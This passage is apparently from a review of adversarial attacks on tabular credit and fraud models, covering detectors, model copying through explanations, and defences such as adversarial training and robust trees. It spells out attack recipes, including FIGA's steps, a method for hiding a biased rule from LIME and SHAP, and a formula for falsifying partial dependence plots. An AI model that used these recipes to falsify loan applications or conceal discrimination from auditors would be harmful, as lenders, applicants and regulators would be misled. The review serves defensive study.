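Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 1% of which contain lies. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applications. It raises 90 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

The table compares this detector with three others, again assuming that 1% of records are manipulated. The third detector in the table wrongly flags 1% of clean records and misses 1% of manipulated ones, which is roughly the accuracy that "Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks" reports for images. The fourth performs similarly to the isolation forest against HopSkipJump on the intensive-care data.

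| Attacks caught | Honest records flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 25% | 3% | 25 | 297 | 8% |

The image study used equal numbers of normal and attacked pictures, so 99% accuracy meant that almost every alarm was correct. At a bank where 1% of applications are manipulated, half of the same detector's alarms would be false.

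Whether a share of 15% is acceptable depends on what a check costs. If it costs €20 to verify a payslip, 585 checks cost €11,700, or €130 for each lie found. That may be worthwhile for a €10,000 loan but not for a €50 card payment. Honest customers also have to wait while the bank checks their documents.

The bank can raise the share of alarms that are correct by applying the detector where manipulation is more common. An attack that minimizes the change tends to end just past the decision boundary, so lies may be more common among narrowly accepted applications. If 10% of those applications contained lies, two out of three of the first detector's alarms would be correct. An attacker could avoid this group by going further past the boundary, but that requires larger lies.

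### A second model instead of a reviewer

In *Explaining to defend*, Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025) use a SHAP-based detector to choose between models instead of alerting a person. They studied neural networks that predict default on peer-to-peer loans, where a platform connects private lenders with borrowers. Adversarial training made their model more resistant to attacks but slightly less accurate on unaltered applications. To avoid this loss, their system sends only applications with suspicious SHAP values to the adversarially trained model.

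On unaltered applications, this raised the ROC AUC by 0.0541 compared with using the adversarially trained model for everyone. This means the system correctly ranked the defaulter as the greater risk in about five more of every hundred pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower. Robustness under attack stayed the same.

This design makes false alarms much less harmful. An honest applicant who triggers the detector doesn't have to send any documents and only gets a decision from a slightly less accurate model. But an attack that the detector misses goes to the model without the extra protection. Robustness didn't change, which suggests that the detector missed few of the tested attacks that could fool that model. If an attacker evaded the detector, the system would be less secure than one that used the adversarially trained model for everyone.

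### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to fool both it and the model. For example, the attacker could add a penalty to LowProFool's objective that rises with the detector's score for manipulation. Against the SHAP ranges of Itzhakev and colleagues, the attacker would try to spread the gain in the model's score over several features, so that each feature's contribution stays within its range.

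Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it has defeated many detectors that did well in their original tests. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper, which Fidel and colleagues cite as evidence that attackers are still ahead. In 2019, Carlini broke an image detector based on interpretability.

Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks on their detector to future work. They noted that such attacks would be difficult because computing SHAP values is not differentiable, so an attacker can't follow a gradient. This is a weak obstacle for tabular data, where some of the best attacks don't use gradients. MOEVA's evolutionary search already compares records by three values, and the detector's output could be a fourth. An attacker without access to the detector could build a similar one from public data and hope that attacks on it also work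 on the original.

The studies on tables offer little evidence about this threat. Itzhakev and colleagues ran attacks that ignored the detector, and they list models with built-in defences as a topic for future research. Renard and colleagues tested no attack algorithm. Straus and colleagues mention no attack on the switch itself in their abstract. The published detection rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to avoid it.

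Verifying documents doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way. An attacker who knows the bank will check her address against an official register still can't change the register. This gives LAD an advantage over an alarm, if its list includes the right entries and the applicant can't forge the proof.

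## How can an attacker use or falsify explanations?

An applicant who knows why a bank rejected her also knows which entries are worth falsifying. If she can collect many explanations, she may be able to copy the model and test false entries on the copy. The bank can also mislead others by building a model whose explanations hide how it treats applicants, for example to keep a regulator from noticing discrimination.

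### Falsifying the most important entries

Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, present a simple attack called FIGA. It makes a record look more like the class the attacker wants to imitate:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate the two classes in the data.
2. For each feature, compare the average values of the two classes to find the direction towards the target class.
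3. Scale every feature from 0 to 1, add up the record's values and multiply the sum by ε. Divide the result equally among the n most important features and move each of them by that amount.
4. Clip any value outside its range, and round whole numbers back towards their original values.

Suppose an applicant's scaled values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. With ε = 0.5 and n = 2, the attack moves each of the top two features by 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.15. If incomes range from zero to €200,000, that means claiming an extra €30,000. (The printed formula for step 2 subtracts the averages in the wrong order, which would move records away from the target class, but the examples in the text have the right direction.)

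FIGA doesn't need explanations of the target model. Its feature ranking comes from the data, and the attacker only needs to know which features the model uses and their average values in each class. A bank therefore can't stop this attack by keeping its explanations secret. In the experiments, however, the researchers used the model's entire training data to compute the averages.

FIGA was tested mainly on detectors of phishing websites. The largest dataset had 348,739 web pages with 52 features each, and the others were three phishing datasets and Adult. The reported average success rate is 94%, although the best results listed for each model and dataset average 99.5%. These rates apply to changes in feature space, where the attack can write any value into any column, even a value no real page could have.

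The researchers then built real phishing pages. To keep the pages working, they only added hidden elements such as links and images, which left eight features they could change. Adding an element can also alter other features, such as the amount of text, so they extracted all the features again from each finished page. The average success rate fell to 13.05%. (The paper's introduction gives 52%, which contradicts the detailed results.)

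| Model | Feature space | Real pages |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 1.4% |
| Standard neural network | 100% | 12.7% |
| Neural network for tables | 100% | 21.1% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 24.0% |
| XGBoost | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 10.7% |

Logistic regression was among the easiest models to fool in feature space but the hardest to fool with real pages. The high rates for the three tree models required ε = 4, the upper limit of the search. At that setting, the attack's target change is four times the sum of the record's original values.

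FIGA and LowProFool use similar statistics in opposite ways. LowProFool avoids features that correlate strongly with the label, whereas FIGA changes the most important features first because the model is likely to respond to them. Gressel and colleagues explicitly reject Ballet and colleagues' argument that attackers should change only the less important features.

The better approach depends on whether anyone checks the record. Visitors to a phishing page don't read its hidden code, so the attacker has no reason to avoid important features. But a loan officer reads the form, so perceptibility matters. In the earlier example of the applicant who claimed extra years at her address, an attack on the most important feature would add €5,000 to her stated income and have a perceptibility of 0.45, compared with 0.095 for the least perceptible attack.

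### An attack that follows SHAP values

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi et al., 2025) presents a black-box attack guided by SHAP values. The attack picks features at random, favouring those with large SHAP values, and changes them by increasing amounts until the predicted label changes. Like HopSkipJump, it then locates the decision boundary by binary search. Finally, it moves individual features back towards their original values as long as the new label holds.

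The researchers tested eight models on five datasets, including one on credit card approval. The attack produced the label they wanted in 95.4% to 100% of cases, with at most ten iterations per record. On the credit data, the success rate was at least 95.7% for every model.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Kazoom and colleagues say their method enforces ranges, whole numbers and business rules, but they don't list the rules for any dataset or report how many altered records were feasible. Some of the reversals may also be correct. In the Balance-Scale dataset, the label gives the side of a scale that goes down, based on the weights and their distances from the centre. If the attack changes a weight, the other side may go down, and the model would then be right to change its prediction.

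The paper also doesn't explain how the attacker, who is supposed to see only the model's labels, would get SHAP values from them. A bank might supply the values with each decision. Otherwise, the attacker would have to estimate them with many additional queries or compute them on a surrogate model, and ten iterations would understate the effort.

The paper's reason for following SHAP values, that changing the feature with the largest one has the greatest effect on the output, is also wrong. As we saw with the loan model, a SHAP value measures how far a feature has already moved the score, not how far changing that feature could still move the score. The attack may still succeed because it tries many changes and keeps those that work, but the paper doesn't compare it with a version that picks features without SHAP.

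### Copying a model through its explanations

An attacker with a good copy of the model can test false data on it without alerting the bank, then submit only the versions that worked. Explanations seem likely to make copying easier. An earlier attack called Autolycus starts with a few records and queries the service for predictions and explanations. It changes the features that the explanations rank highest, submits the changed records, and trains a copy of the model on all the responses.

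*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang et al., 2026) investigates which part of the explanation helps Autolycus. SHAP and LIME both rank the features. LIME also divides each numerical column into bins and returns the edges of the bin containing the record's value, such as "income between €28,000 and €35,000". An attacker can use these edges as values to try next.

The researchers tested the attack on six public datasets and five types of model, from logistic regression to random forests. In most cases the attacker could send 1,000 queries. The researchers measured fidelity, the share of new records on which the copy and the original model agree.

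- **Rankings did not help overall.** Choosing features by their SHAP ranking instead of at random changed the fidelity by −0.16 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. For LIME's ranking, the difference was −0.64 points. Rankings helped in some cases and hurt in others.
- **Bin edges helped with numerical features.** They raised the fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points, with the largest gains on a dataset of 17 crops.
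- **Attackers could compute useful edges themselves.** By default, LIME places the edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its background data, so they depend on the records and not on the model. In the 12 cases where the edges clearly helped, edges from the attacker's own records worked as well as those from the service.

The attacker needs few records for this. On the crop data, edges computed from one record per crop gave about the same gain as the service's edges for the two models reported. The service's edges were clearly better only when the attacker's records covered fewer than half of the classes, and even then the attacker's own edges raised fidelity by about 20 points.

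Magara and colleagues used these results to build Cutpurse, an attack that works without requesting explanations. It computes its own bin edges, creates varied records by combining existing ones, and searches for the decision boundary between pairs of records with different labels. The table compares Cutpurse's fidelity with that of Autolycus, with and without bin edges.

| Dataset and model | Autolycus, ranking only | Autolycus, ranking and bin edges | Cutpurse, no explanations |
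|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, logistic regression | 39.5% | 80.4% | **91.6%** |
| Crops, decision tree | 39.7% | 77.6% | **89.9%** |
| Crops, naive Bayes | 56.0% | **80.9%** | 75.4% |
| Handwritten digits, random forest | 50.5% | 51.2% | **73.4%** |

On datasets with numerical features, Cutpurse beat the full version of Autolycus by an average of 6.9 points and the version without bin edges by 16.3. On purely categorical data, it did 2.5 points worse than Autolycus. A service that only hides the bin edges would therefore stop the older attack but not a slightly better one.

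In the experiments, the attacker knows the type of model, sees its probabilities and has a few realistic records. The experiments cover only the default versions of LIME and SHAP, and other types of explanation can reveal much more. Magara and colleagues cite studies that reconstructed linear models exactly from gradients and built accurate surrogates from counterfactuals.

In the first loan example, the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary is proportional to the model's weights. If the bank gave the applicant this change as a counterfactual explanation, she could work out the linear model's entire decision rule from one rejected application. A counterfactual that changes only her income would reveal a single point on the boundary. For a tree ensemble or a neural network, even many counterfactuals may leave parts of the boundary unknown.

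### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

Ordinary attacks on a record can shift its attributions by accident, but a model's owner can also falsify attributions deliberately by changing the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how to do this with a model that discriminates.

Their method exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial records. LIME's are random samples, while SHAP replaces some of the record's values with values from other records, which can produce implausible combinations. An owner can detect such records and treat them differently:

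1. Produce artificial records in the same way as LIME or SHAP.
2. Train a detector to tell them apart from real records.
3. If a record looks real, apply the biased rule.
4. If it looks artificial, apply a harmless rule that ignores the sensitive feature.

For example, a lender could reject every real female applicant but judge artificial records only by whether the applicant has a telephone. Since nearly all of the explainer's queries are artificial, the explanation would indicate that the decision depends on having a telephone.

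Slack and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and German Credit. The biased rules used race in the first two and gender in German Credit. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. When the owner did not try to hide the bias, LIME and SHAP both identified the sensitive feature as the most important. With the detector in place, they gave most of the importance to unrelated features, while decisions on real records stayed almost the same. *SHLIME* also repeats the COMPAS experiment, with nearly identical results.

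The deception depends on how well the detector works. Chauhan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of artificial records the detector finds with the share of records it flags that are artificial, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME failed abruptly once the score reached about 0.75. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually. LIME's artificial records may be especially easy to detect because they can contain values such as an age of 34.6 when all real ages are whole numbers.

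An auditor could find the bias that LIME and SHAP miss by comparing the lender's decisions on real records of men and women with similar finances, because the lender in the example still rejects real women.

### A reply that multiplies the two scores

Chauhan and colleagues proposed SHLIME as a countermeasure. It multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score to try to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's slower decline. On COMPAS, its explanations stayed more than 80% accurate by the researchers' measure until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then gradually worsened.

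This offers little protection, because the owner chooses the detector and can keep improving it until it passes that point. The researchers also tested SHLIME only against detectors built for either LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector built for SHLIME and leave this to future work. An owner could start by training one detector on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate.

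Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores has a more basic flaw, because the owner can hide a feature by reducing just one of its scores to zero. If LIME correctly gives gender a score of 0.4 but the owner has pushed its SHAP score to zero, the product is zero. The product also loses the direction of the effect, since two negative scores give a positive one. An auditor would learn more by comparing the two scores and investigating any large disagreement.

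### Falsifying a plot of the whole model

A partial dependence plot describes a model's general behaviour instead of a single decision. To show the effect of age on an insurance model, it sets everybody's age to 20, averages the predictions, then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. This creates impossible records, such as a 20-year-old who has held a driving licence for 40 years.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, use these records to produce any plot the owner wants. Their detector learns to tell real records from random combinations of values. Real-looking records keep their original predictions. For the others, the model returns

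(D − (1 − λ) × ρ) ÷ λ,

where D is the average the owner wants to show at that age, λ is the share of records that the detector considers artificial, and ρ is the average prediction for the rest.

Suppose the owner wants the plot to show 0.10 claims per year at every age. At age 20, the detector classifies 60% of the altered records as artificial, and the other 40% have an average prediction of 0.16. The model must then return (0.10 − 0.4 × 0.16) ÷ 0.6 = 0.06 for the artificial records. Young drivers still get the higher prediction, but the plot shows no effect of age.

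The attack flattened the plots for drivers' age and vehicle value in a model trained on about 100,000 French insurance policies, and those for age and race on COMPAS. It works best when features are closely related, because changing one then produces many implausible records. But in a simulation where the features had correlations of only 0.3, it still flattened the plot for one of them and left 92% of the original predictions unchanged.

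If λ is small, the model can be required to predict an impossible value, such as −0.14 claims per year with λ = 0.2 in the example above. Extreme values like this can reveal the attack. Xin and colleagues recommend drawing a separate curve for each record in addition to the average. In their COMPAS example, the anomaly was visible in the full set of curves but largely hidden in the curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles. They also warn that an owner might refine the attack to make the curves look less suspicious.

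According to Xin and colleagues, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers, in its guidance, to supply such interpretability plots for tree-based pricing models. The researchers advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair, particularly when the company supplying the plot benefits from the result.

### Reassigning scores between people

Comparing real decisions would expose the biased lender, unless the lender also falsifies those. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the model's scores and each person's protected group. It sorts people by score and goes through the list several times. Whenever a member of one group is directly above a member of the other, it swaps their places and scores with a fixed probability.

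On a diabetes dataset, some settings reduced the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.47 to almost zero, and the SHAP value of gender also fell to about zero. But the same settings worsened another fairness measure, equalised odds, from 0.03 to between −0.23 and −0.26. On German Credit, the ratio of the two groups' rates started at 0.90, where 1 means equality, and only three of the six settings moved it closer to 1. Khan and Khan show no SHAP results for this dataset.

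Whether this is deceptive depends on who receives the new scores. If a bank bases its decisions on them, the gap between the groups really does narrow, although some applicants get decisions meant for others. If the bank shows them only to the auditor, it has falsified the evidence. Comparing the audited scores with the decisions applicants received would show which case applies.

### The legal duty to give reasons

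Lenders in the United States can't respond to these threats by keeping their reasons secret. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that rejects an application to give specific reasons, either in the rejection notice or on request. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so an explanation like the one about the telephone would break the rule. But the duty is narrow. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

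Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. Xin and colleagues note that scholars disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit assessment (C-203/22) that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

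The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The main duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

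None of these laws requires a lender to offer unlimited explanations of invented records. A lender can explain each real decision and still limit the number of queries, which would hinder attacks such as Cutpurse that need hundreds of answers. It can also choose a counterfactual that changes only one or two entries, because the shortest change across all entries reveals more about the model.

Telling applicants the true reason they were refused a loan will help some of them lie. If the rejection notice mentions length of residence, an applicant might reapply and claim five more years at her address. But the lender has her first application, so it can compare the two and ask for proof of any entry that has changed.

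## Which defences make the classifier itself harder to fool?

A detector does not change the classifier, so an attack that gets past the detector still works. Other defences change the classifier by training it on disguised records or by choosing decision rules that small lies rarely affect. A bank can also verify the entries the classifier receives, or give less weight to those it cannot verify. Each of these defences has drawbacks, often including some for honest applicants.

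### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss on the training records as small as possible. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues proposed, minimises the loss that remains after an attack:

minimise over θ the average, over all records (x, y), of max L(f_θ(x + r), y) for r in Δ.

Here y is the record's true label, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Δ can be defined by a norm limit or, as in the cost-based training described earlier, by a budget in dollars. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence.

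Suppose the first loan model, with the weights (2, −2, 1), is still in training. The next training record is a borrower who earned €34,000, owed €10,250, had lived at his address for 6 years and later defaulted. His record is (−0.1, 0.05, 0) and his score is −0.3, so the model correctly rejects him. If an attacker may change each entry by up to 0.1 standard deviations, one training step works as follows:

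1. **Attack the record with the weights held fixed.** The worst change adds €1,000 to his income, takes €500 off his debts and adds half a year at the address. His score rises by 0.5 to +0.2, and the model accepts him.
2. **Compute the loss for the true label.** He still defaulted, whatever the form says. The logistic loss for "reject" is ln(1 + e^score), which the attack has raised from 0.55 to 0.80.
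3. **Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.** With a step size of 0.1, the model's constant term falls from 0 to −0.055, and the weights for debts and address shrink slightly. The same disguise now scores +0.14.
4. **Move on to the next record** and attack the updated model.

The step also affects honest applicants. One who earns €35,200 and is average in every other way scored +0.04 before the step and −0.015 after it, so the model now rejects her. Reliable borrowers in the training data push the constant term back up, and the finished model is a compromise between the two groups.

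Adversarial training also takes more computing time. If each attack uses ten steps of PGD, every update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

### Results from TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 networks trained with and without this defence on five datasets: Lending Club, phishing websites, botnet traffic, malware and intensive-care patients. It used the same five network designs as the earlier tests of CAA, and CAA was again the attack.

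The researchers also tested whether synthetic training records help. Five of their six methods were generative models, such as CTGAN and TVAE, which learn to produce new records that resemble the real ones. The sixth, Cutmix, combines half the features of one record with half those of another from the same class. The researchers paired each batch of real records with a synthetic batch of the same size, and in adversarial training they attacked half of each.

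The table shows the share of bad Lending Club loans that each network still recognised after the attack. The figure in brackets is the share of good loans that the network wrongly flagged without an attack, derived from the accuracy and recall in the benchmark's detailed results.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial, with CTGAN | Adversarial, with TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
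| TabTransformer | 7.9% (38%) | 70.3% (45%) | 78.5% (54%) | 66.5% (40%) |
| RLN | 0.0% (37%) | 63.0% (39%) | 54.3% (46%) | 64.3% (38%) |
| VIME | 2.4% (36%) | 10.4% (35%) | 76.8% (53%) | 66.1% (39%) |
| STG | 53.6% (36%) | 12.1% (6%) | 81.2% (58%) | 67.8% (39%) |
| TabNet | 0.4% (35%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) |

Adversarial training raised RLN's detection rate for disguised bad loans from zero to 63%, and the network flagged only slightly more good borrowers than before. Part of TabTransformer's improvement, however, comes from flagging more borrowers overall, including good ones.

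The bracketed figures matter because the benchmark's robustness score counts only the attacked class, here the bad loans, so a model that rejects every applicant gets a perfect score. One version of TabNet did this, recognising 100% of bad loans before and after the attack. STG's 81.2% with CTGAN is the highest score in the table, but it would also reject 58% of good borrowers. TVAE gave a much better trade-off, with four of the five networks recognising about two thirds of the disguised bad loans while flagging 38% to 40% of the good ones.

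In Simonetto and colleagues' own results, adversarial training did not improve robustness in all cases, although they write that it did. On Lending Club, STG became worse and TabNet labelled every loan as good. STG's ROC AUC fell only from 0.709 to 0.679, so it could still rank loans almost as well as before. Its decision threshold was probably in the wrong place, which a bank could correct.

On the phishing data, adversarial training raised STG's score from 58% to 90%, but the share of legitimate sites it flagged rose from 9% to 22%. The malware networks needed no defence, since they still detected at least 93% of malicious files after the attack. On Lending Club, synthetic records helped little without adversarial training, and none of the six methods brought TabTransformer, RLN or VIME above about 10%.

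The benchmark also tests whether a network's ordinary accuracy predicts its robustness. With standard training, the correlation was only 0.15 on Lending Club, so a bank can't choose a robust model from its usual test results. With adversarial training, the correlation rose to 0.76. Some of that increase occurs because both measures count only the attacked class, so a network that flags all loans or none gets the same extreme value on both.

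In FraudBench, adversarial training also helped on Lending Club as measured by PR-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, while clipping extreme values did not. Disguised records can also help without changing the model's weights, as they did when used as context for TabPFNv2.

### Training against one attack and facing another

A bank doesn't know which attack it will face, so *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* trained models against one attack and tested them against others. It used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three types of model: logistic regression, a standard neural network and a transformer for tabular data.

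FGSM, PGD and DeepFool could change only the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, and share of the credit limit in use. The fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, set some of these numbers to their minimum or maximum and could also swap the loan's purpose or the applicant's ZIP code. This gives the attacker more control than most real applicants would have, because lenders usually get card balances from a credit bureau.

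Each defended model was trained on 80% ordinary and 20% attacked records. The "mixed" version combined all four attacks. The table shows the neural network's ROC AUC, with the best result for each test in bold.

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | **0.901** | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
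| PGD | 0.895 | **0.954** | **0.959** | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | **0.901** | 0.853 |
| Noise | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | **0.873** |
| Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

Training against FGSM also protected the network against PGD, but not against noise. Training against noise gave no protection against FGSM or PGD. The researchers conclude that mixed training gives the most balanced robustness. Its lowest result in the table, 0.867, is higher than any other row's, but the undefended network's lowest is 0.855, so the gain is small. Mixed training raised the transformer's lowest result from 0.856 to 0.875 but lowered logistic regression's from 0.861 to 0.858.

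The conclusion is weaker still on a second dataset, from the lending platform Prosper. There, the neural networks trained on FGSM or PGD alone did better than the mixed one on all five tests, though some of the differences are smaller than the variation between test runs.

Some of the high values in the table are suspicious. The network trained on FGSM has an AUC of 0.952 on attacked loans and only 0.897 on unaltered ones, so it identifies defaulters better when they lie. FGSM moves each of the four numbers by a tenth of its range, and the results suggest that it altered only the defaulters' records. The researchers acknowledge that the network can therefore learn to recognise the shift itself. It might not recognise an applicant who lied by a different amount. The researchers consider the smaller improvements against DeepFool more genuine, because DeepFool changes each record only as much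 as it needs to.

A tenth of the range can also be a very large misstatement. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values but don't give the cut-off for income. If the highest remaining income was $250,000, the attack could add $25,000 to a reported income.

The undefended models' AUC of about 0.90 is unusually high. The networks in TabularBench reach only 0.71 to 0.72 on Lending Club, and the models for Prosper reach 0.70 to 0.71. This may be because the study keeps ZIP code as a feature. If ZIP code is unusually informative, that would also explain why attacks that could not change it did so little damage. On Prosper, DeepFool reduced the undefended neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.545, close to guessing, and mixed training raised it to 0.759.

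Mixed training hardly changed the neural network's AUC on honest applications, but it changed the network's decisions. The share of defaulters it caught fell from 77.3% to 71.9%, while the share of reliable borrowers it accepted rose from 82.5% to 86.2%. A lender adopting such a model would have to set the threshold again before comparing costs.

### Carrying a change through to the engineered features

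Fraud detection models usually use engineered features as well as what the customer enters. Software computes these features by combining each transaction with earlier ones, for example to get the total spent on a card in the past hour. An attack that edits these features directly can create values that no series of transactions could produce.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* by changing only the raw transaction and then updating everything that depends on it. They developed the method at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software.

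For example, suppose a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including $100 on the current purchase. If the fraudster reduces the purchase to $50, the hourly total must fall to $1,150. If the fraudster switches to another stolen card, the count of recent transactions on the card goes back to 1. The effect of changing the time of purchase is harder to work out, because it alters which earlier transactions fall within the hour. Recomputing the features exactly for every attempted attack would be slow, so the researchers estimate them. For busy merchants, they look up the average value at the new time. For features based on few transactions, they train models to predict the change, and they drop features that these models predict badly.

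Training then works as follows:

1. Train a tree ensemble on the unaltered transactions.
2. Select some of the frauds in the training data. The final version used 5%.
3. For each fraud, try different changes to the raw entries, update the engineered features and keep the change that lowers the fraud score most. Continue until the attack reaches its cost limit or finds no further improvement.
4. Replace the original frauds with the disguised ones and add more trees to the ensemble.
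5. Attack the frauds in a separate validation set. Repeat from step 2 until performance under attack stops improving.

The search needs only the model's scores, so it works for trees. The researchers interviewed fraud experts and assigned each change a cost from 0 to 100: 3 for hiding the network address, 4 for faking the location, up to 18 for changing the time, up to 26 for changing the amount, 33 for a new card number, and 49 for a completely different card.

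The experiment used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The researchers measured how many frauds the model caught while flagging at most 1% of legitimate payments, because analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts. Moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%, with the largest loss for models trained against the most aggressive attacks.

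A model trained only on attacks with a cost of up to 30, which rules out new cards, resisted low-cost attacks better than models trained on more expensive attacks. The bank therefore has to decide which fraudsters it is most worried about when choosing how to train its model.

This is the most realistic of the training experiments, because the attacker can change only what a fraudster controls. But the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Training and testing also seem to have used the same search method, so the results may not hold against a fraudster who uses a different one.

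### Training on unrealistic attacks

An attack that obeys domain constraints takes more work to build and more time to run than ordinary PGD, so adversarial training would be easier if PGD examples protected a model against both. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Depending on the task, unrealistic examples either protected a model as well as realistic ones or helped only a little.

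The instalment formula in Lending Club suggests one way such training can fail. Suppose PGD lowers the loan amount in every training attack but leaves the instalment unchanged. The model can then learn to treat a mismatch between the two as a warning sign. This doesn't help against a real applicant who asks for a smaller loan, because the lender's software calculates a matching instalment. A thorough attack would search for consistent records once mismatched ones stopped working, but PGD finds consistent records only by chance.

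Unrealistic attacks are even less suitable for testing a defence. In TabularBench, as in the earlier tests on Lending Club, an attack that ignored the constraints made even the most vulnerable networks look safe.

### Splits that allow for a lie

Another defence for tree ensembles is to allow for falsified values when choosing each split. An ordinary decision tree picks the threshold that best separates the training records. If many records fall just below that threshold, a small false change to their values moves them across it.

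In an example with ten past borrowers, five defaulted, with incomes of €20,000, €22,000, €28,000, €29,000 and €29,500. Five repaid, with incomes of €31,000, €36,000, €38,000, €40,000 and €45,000. The tree may split on income or on whether the credit register shows an earlier default. The register split misclassifies two of the ten, but applicants can't edit the register. The table shows how many mistakes each split makes if everybody is honest, and if every defaulter may overstate their income.

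| Accept if | Honest | Overstated by up to €3,000 | Overstated by up to €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is above €30,000 | **0** | 3 | 4 |
| Income is above €33,000 | 1 | **1** | 4 |
| Income is above €39,700 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The register shows no default | 2 | 2 | **2** |

An ordinary tree splits at €30,000, which separates the ten borrowers perfectly. A tree that allows for lies of €3,000 splits at €33,000. That threshold stops three defaulters but also rejects the reliable borrower who earns €31,000. If lies can reach €10,000, no income threshold is worth using, and the tree splits on the register instead.

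*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this principle for single trees and boosted ensembles. For each possible split, the method assumes the attacker moves every record near the threshold to the side where it does most harm. It then picks the split that scores best under that assumption. Checking every combination of moves takes too long, so the method approximates the worst case with a few representative combinations.

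TREANT, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, lets the defender describe the attacker through rules with costs, such as "may add €1,000 to income at a cost of 1, up to three times". It also tracks how much of the budget an attacker has spent on earlier splits. GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2021) calculates the worst case with a formula, which makes training much faster. It accepts separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, which the loan example needs because no applicant gains by understating her income.

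### What a certificate guarantees

If an attack on a model fails, a better attack may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a particular record by proving that no permitted change to it can reverse the decision. For example, if a model has a single split, at an income of €33,000, and applicants can overstate their income by at most €3,000, every rejected applicant who really earns €30,000 or less has such a certificate.

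A quick way to check whether an attacker can fool an ensemble is to add up the best result the attacker could get from each tree. For example, a model approves loan applicants whose total score is above zero, and its three trees give one applicant −0.5, −0.3 and +0.1. The highest scores she could get from the three trees with permitted changes are −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. These add up to −0.1, so she cannot get the loan by lying within the permitted limits.

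If the third tree could give her +0.4 instead, the sum would be +0.1 and the method would prove nothing. She might be able to reach all three scores at once, or that might be impossible because the first tree requires an income above €33,000 and the third requires one below €31,000. The exact search by Kantchelian and colleagues can determine which is true, but it takes longer.

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack reverses 30% of decisions and certificates cover 50%, then between 50% and 70% of decisions are robust. The remaining 20% may or may not be robust, and finding out would take a stronger attack or a better proof.

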